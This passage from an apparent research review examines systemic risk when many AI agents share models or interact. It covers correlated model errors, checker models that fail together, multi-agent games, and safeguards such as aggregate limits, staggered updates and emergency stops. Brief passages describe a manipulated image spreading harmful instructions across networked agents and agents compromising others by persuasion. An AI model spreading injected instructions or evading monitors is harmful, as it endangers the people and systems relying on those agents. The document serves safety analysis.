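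This follows almost directly from the assumption that new agents are, on average, as exposed to the shock as the existing ones, which is reasonable if all the agents run on one model. The assumption does not specify how often such a model fails or how much harm a failure does. Nagaraj and Lee state that all their numbers are illustrative, and they regard estimating the real ones as the main unsolved problem.

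Using several models does lower the floor if their faults are independent. In the same example, with the agents divided equally among the models, the expected shortfall changes as follows:

| Number of models | Expected shortfall per agent | Average harm per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.18 |

Splitting the agents between two models helps surprisingly little. Each fault affects only half the agents, but faults occur almost twice as often because either model can have one.

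Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring can't remove this floor and that regulators should act in advance to limit dependence on any single model. Kohli considers this conclusion incomplete, because varying the risk rules of simulated investment agents reduced market-wide selling but adding model providers did not.

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies looked at different events. Nagaraj and Lee studied a fault that reaches every agent using a model, and Kohli also found that having more providers limits the damage from such a fault. The selling that did not fall with more providers came mostly from rules that worked correctly.

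Changing the agents' rules helped even when a fault affected every provider. When all the models were falsely pessimistic, Kohli's simulated market fell by 1.22%, but by only 0.64% if agents had varied risk settings, traded more slowly and faced a limit on their total trading. Varying agents' rules therefore looks like the better first step when they act on something they share, such as a price or a power line. The number of models matters more when agents hardly affect one another, as when they screen job applicants for different firms.

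### How often different models make the same mistake

The benefit of using ten models depends on their faults being independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two language models give the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if each had picked a wrong answer at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more possible answers per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

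Pairs of models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. Pairs of accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. Choosing the best model from each of several companies is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems.

Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people tend to choose those too. That matters little for safety, since agents that make the same tempting mistake still fail together. Errors in the official answers are a bigger problem for the study. If an official answer is wrong, two models that give the right answer are counted as agreeing on a mistake, and this would happen most often with accurate models.

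#### Why pairs of models don't tell the whole story

Measuring pairs of models can miss the danger that all of them fail together. Suppose three agents, A, B and C, each fail on half of all days. In each of two populations, four kinds of day are equally common:

| Kind of day | Population 1: who fails | Population 2: who fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | Nobody |
| 2 | Only A | A and B |
| 3 | Only B | A and C |
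| 4 | Only C | B and C |

In both populations, any two agents fail together on a quarter of days, as often as they would if they failed independently. But all three fail together on a quarter of days in the first population and never in the second.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, looked for shared errors in 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while the correlations between pairs of models had suggested about 2.1%. No method of choosing among the models' answers, such as a vote, could therefore have been right on more than 94.8% of these problems.

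With only 17 such problems, the true ratio between the two figures could plausibly be from 1.7 to 3.4. A mistake in the official answers or the automatic grading would also look like a failure by every model, so a few such mistakes could account for much of the gap.

#### Models that check other models

Owners often use a second model to check the first, which fails if both accept the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and the correlation between these errors is ρ, then both accept a false claim with probability

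p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applied this to 15 openly available models, using a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The correlation averaged 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was nearly the same, at 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for different-family pairs. With another type of classifier, the share was slightly higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

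The formula shows why using a checker from a different family helps so little. If each model wrongly accepts 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving each model's error rate, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces them to 4.2%. An owner should therefore choose a checker for its accuracy first and consider its family second.

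### Experiments with many interacting agents

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) tested a problem much like the charging example. Four agents repeatedly decided whether to use a resource that could serve only two of them at a time. If each had decided by tossing a coin, they would have overloaded it in 31.25% of rounds. Agents running on large models, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet, overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds, and agents running on smaller models in 53.8%.

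The agents probably made similar choices because they reasoned similarly, and agents do badly in this task when they choose alike. The comparison between large and small models is weak, because the 43 runs also differed in other ways, and the models are now old. Instructions also had a large effect. Giving the agents personalities could reduce the overloads or raise them to as many as 89% of rounds.

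*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) used three games in which the group does best if everyone cooperates but each agent gains by being selfish. Agents copied the strategies that had earned the most. With 64 agents, selfish strategies took over in all three games and the group's total earnings collapsed. Groups of four agents cooperated more and lost much less in two of the games.

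A simple game shows why cooperation is harder in larger groups. Each player can put $1 into a pot, which is doubled and shared equally among all players. A contributor gets back 50 cents of each dollar with four players, but only about 3 cents with 64. If players then copy the highest earner, selfishness spreads quickly. Companies that replace their agents with whichever one scores best alone would select agents in much the same way. Real companies also have contracts, laws and reputations to protect, which the game leaves out.

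#### Agents that copy one another

Nagaraj and Lee showed that agents can also create a common risk by reacting to one another, even without a shared model. Let λ be the share of the other agents' average harm that each agent adds to its own. The average harm then rises from μ to μ/(1 − λ), which has the same form as the effect of feedback gain in a market. If λ never changes, these reactions only make existing risks larger. If λ rises under stress, all the agents become more harmful at the same time, even if each runs on a different model.

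In their example, μ is 0.15, and λ is 0.1 in normal conditions and 0.6 under stress. Average harm is then about 0.17 in normal conditions and 0.375 under stress. Dividing the agents into separate groups helps only if stress affects each group independently, which is unlikely in a general crisis.

Nagaraj and Lee call the rise in λ a conjecture, and the closest evidence they cite is mostly reassuring. Hansen and Lee repeated a herding experiment in which participants can trust their own information or follow the crowd. Language models relied on their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for finance professionals. However, after the researchers told the models to maximise profit, some began to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable. Owners are likely to give trading agents that instruction, and nobody has yet tested whether the models follow the crowd more under stress.

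### Where the comparison with markets breaks down

Markets differ from most other uses of AI agents in several ways that affect both the danger and the remedies:

| | Electronic markets | Many other uses of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| What links the agents | A public price that all can see | A shared model, network or data source, messages, or nothing |
| Speed of feedback | Milliseconds to minutes | Often hours to months |
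| Who can stop everyone | The exchange | Usually nobody |
| Undoing mistakes | Exchanges can cancel some trades | Some actions are permanent |
| Records | Exchanges log every order and trade | Each owner keeps its own, if any |

Many populations of agents are safer than a market because their members affect each other less. If 10,000 agents each tutor one child, a bad lesson from one doesn't make the others teach worse, so nothing like a flash crash can happen, although a fault in a common model could still affect every child at once. Slower feedback also gives people time to step in. The steepest part of the 2010 crash took about four minutes. If an agent starts rejecting good job applicants on Monday and somebody stops it on Tuesday, the harm is limited to one day's rejections.

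But someone has to notice the problem first, and a public price makes that much easier. When shares became very cheap in 2010, anyone could see it and profit by buying them. There is no comparable signal when an applicant is wrongly rejected. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that use language models to rank applicants and interview the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

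Much of that 20% may be deserved, because all the firms in the simulation were filling the same job and an unsuitable applicant should rank low at each of them. But if the models share a mistaken preference, applicants can't escape it by applying elsewhere, and no firm loses enough to notice the mistake. A market would probably correct such an error within days, while in hiring it could persist for years.

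Unlike most trading programs, AI agents can also be linked by reading one another's messages. Hammond and colleagues cite a simulation in which a single manipulated image spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of agents. If each compromised agent compromises one more at every step, the total doubles and passes a million after 20 steps.

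Nagaraj and Lee modelled this kind of spread too. An outbreak dies out if each compromised agent compromises fewer than one other on average, but it can reach a large share of the population if the average is above one. Suppose an average agent passes the problem to 0.8 others through technical links, such as shared passwords, and to 0.4 others by persuading them in ordinary language. The total is 1.2, and an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 31% of the agents. A security team that checked only the technical links would measure 0.8 and expect any outbreak to die out. The result assumes that a persuaded agent is as infectious as a hacked one, which may not be true.

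Perhaps the most serious difference is that some of the harm agents do cannot be undone. After the 2010 crash, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades, but nobody can recall private medical records that an agent has sent to a stranger, or restore a database after an agent has deleted the only copy. Nagaraj and Lee show that only prevention lowers the risk of such permanent harm. This result also assumes that no reviewer can catch the action before it takes effect. The assumption no longer holds if an owner makes agents wait for approval before taking permanent actions, though this slows them down.

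### Measures that carry over from markets

The charging agents, the investment agents and the trading programs of 2010 all needed to be tested together with the other agents they interacted with. Hammond and colleagues recommend such tests, along with simulations and checks on how well the simulations match reality. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) also argues for studying populations, and points out that people design the rules for how agents interact. If a simulation shows that a set of rules leads to trouble, designers can change it without having to improve each agent.

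An owner could test for a common cause of failure without simulating the whole world, by giving 1,000 agents the same 1,000 tasks and counting the failures on each task. If each agent fails on 0.1% of tasks, there will be about 1,000 failures in a million attempts. Independent failures would be spread across the tasks at about one per task, while a common fault could put all 1,000 on a single task. The average score would be the same in both cases, which is why the owner has to count failures by task. The test can detect a common fault only if one of the 1,000 tasks triggers it.

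It also requires knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid this by asking two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because these look the same as correct answers.

Testing for harmful interaction is harder, because the simulated network, price or queue must respond to the agents as the real one would. In the charging example, the simulation only has to add up the power drawn each minute, but a market simulation has to model who will buy when prices fall, and a wrong guess could make a dangerous population look safe.

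#### Limits on the total

Limits on individual agents can still allow large combined losses. Suppose 10,000 customer-service agents may each refund up to $500 a day, and together they normally refund $20,000. If a common fault made every agent pay the maximum, they would pay out $5 million without any agent exceeding its limit. A combined daily limit of $50,000 would stop the payments at 1% of that. Ten independent failures would add at most $5,000 to a normal day, so the total would rarely reach the combined limit. However, the limit would delay refunds after a product recall, when many customers are owed money.

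This is easy for one company but much harder across many. No company in the charging example knows what the other companies' agents draw, so the network operator would have to set the limit. Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could limit how many agents interact at once, or charge more when a system is crowded, as some cities do with road traffic. Nagaraj and Lee would also limit how many agents depend on one model. That helps only to the extent that other models have different faults, and the evidence on shared errors suggests that they have many of the same ones.

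#### Varied rules and staggered updates

Varying the rules does little harm when agents have several nearly equally good options. If the charging agents were spread evenly over four two-hour periods, the peak would be 17.5 megawatts instead of 70. Some households would pay slightly more for electricity, but the network would keep working for everyone. An agent tested alone would score slightly worse on cost, so an owner who judged agents only by that score would remove the variation that prevents the overload.

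Owners can stagger updates in the same way, as Hammond and colleagues suggest for the most important systems. If an owner gives a new version to 100 of 10,000 agents and waits a week before updating the rest, a fault that appears within days affects only 1% of the agents. Waiting doesn't help with a fault that stays hidden until a rare event triggers it. It also leaves most agents exposed for longer when the update fixes a security weakness.

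#### A way to stop everyone

Hammond and colleagues also recommend enforced pauses, or a return to an earlier strategy, when a system's behaviour crosses a set threshold. These measures are modelled on market circuit breakers, but outside markets there is usually no exchange to operate them. A power network can cut off chargers and a payment company can freeze transfers, because all the actions pass through them. No organisation has that control over agents that send emails or screen applicants for thousands of separate firms.

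If most agents in some field run on three companies' models, those companies could stop the agents within minutes, even if the agents have many different owners. Relying on so few companies lets one fault reach many agents, but it would also make the agents easier to stop. This wouldn't work for agents whose owners run openly available models on their own computers, or for agents that switch automatically to another provider.

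A stop also has to leave things in a safe state. A market can close overnight, but a hospital that relies on agents to sort incoming patients needs people ready to take over at once. An agent halted halfway through moving a company's records could leave both copies incomplete. A switch that stops 10,000 agents is also a possible common cause of failure, since pressing it by mistake would stop them all at once. Owners should therefore test the stop on the whole population as well, including how the agents restart.
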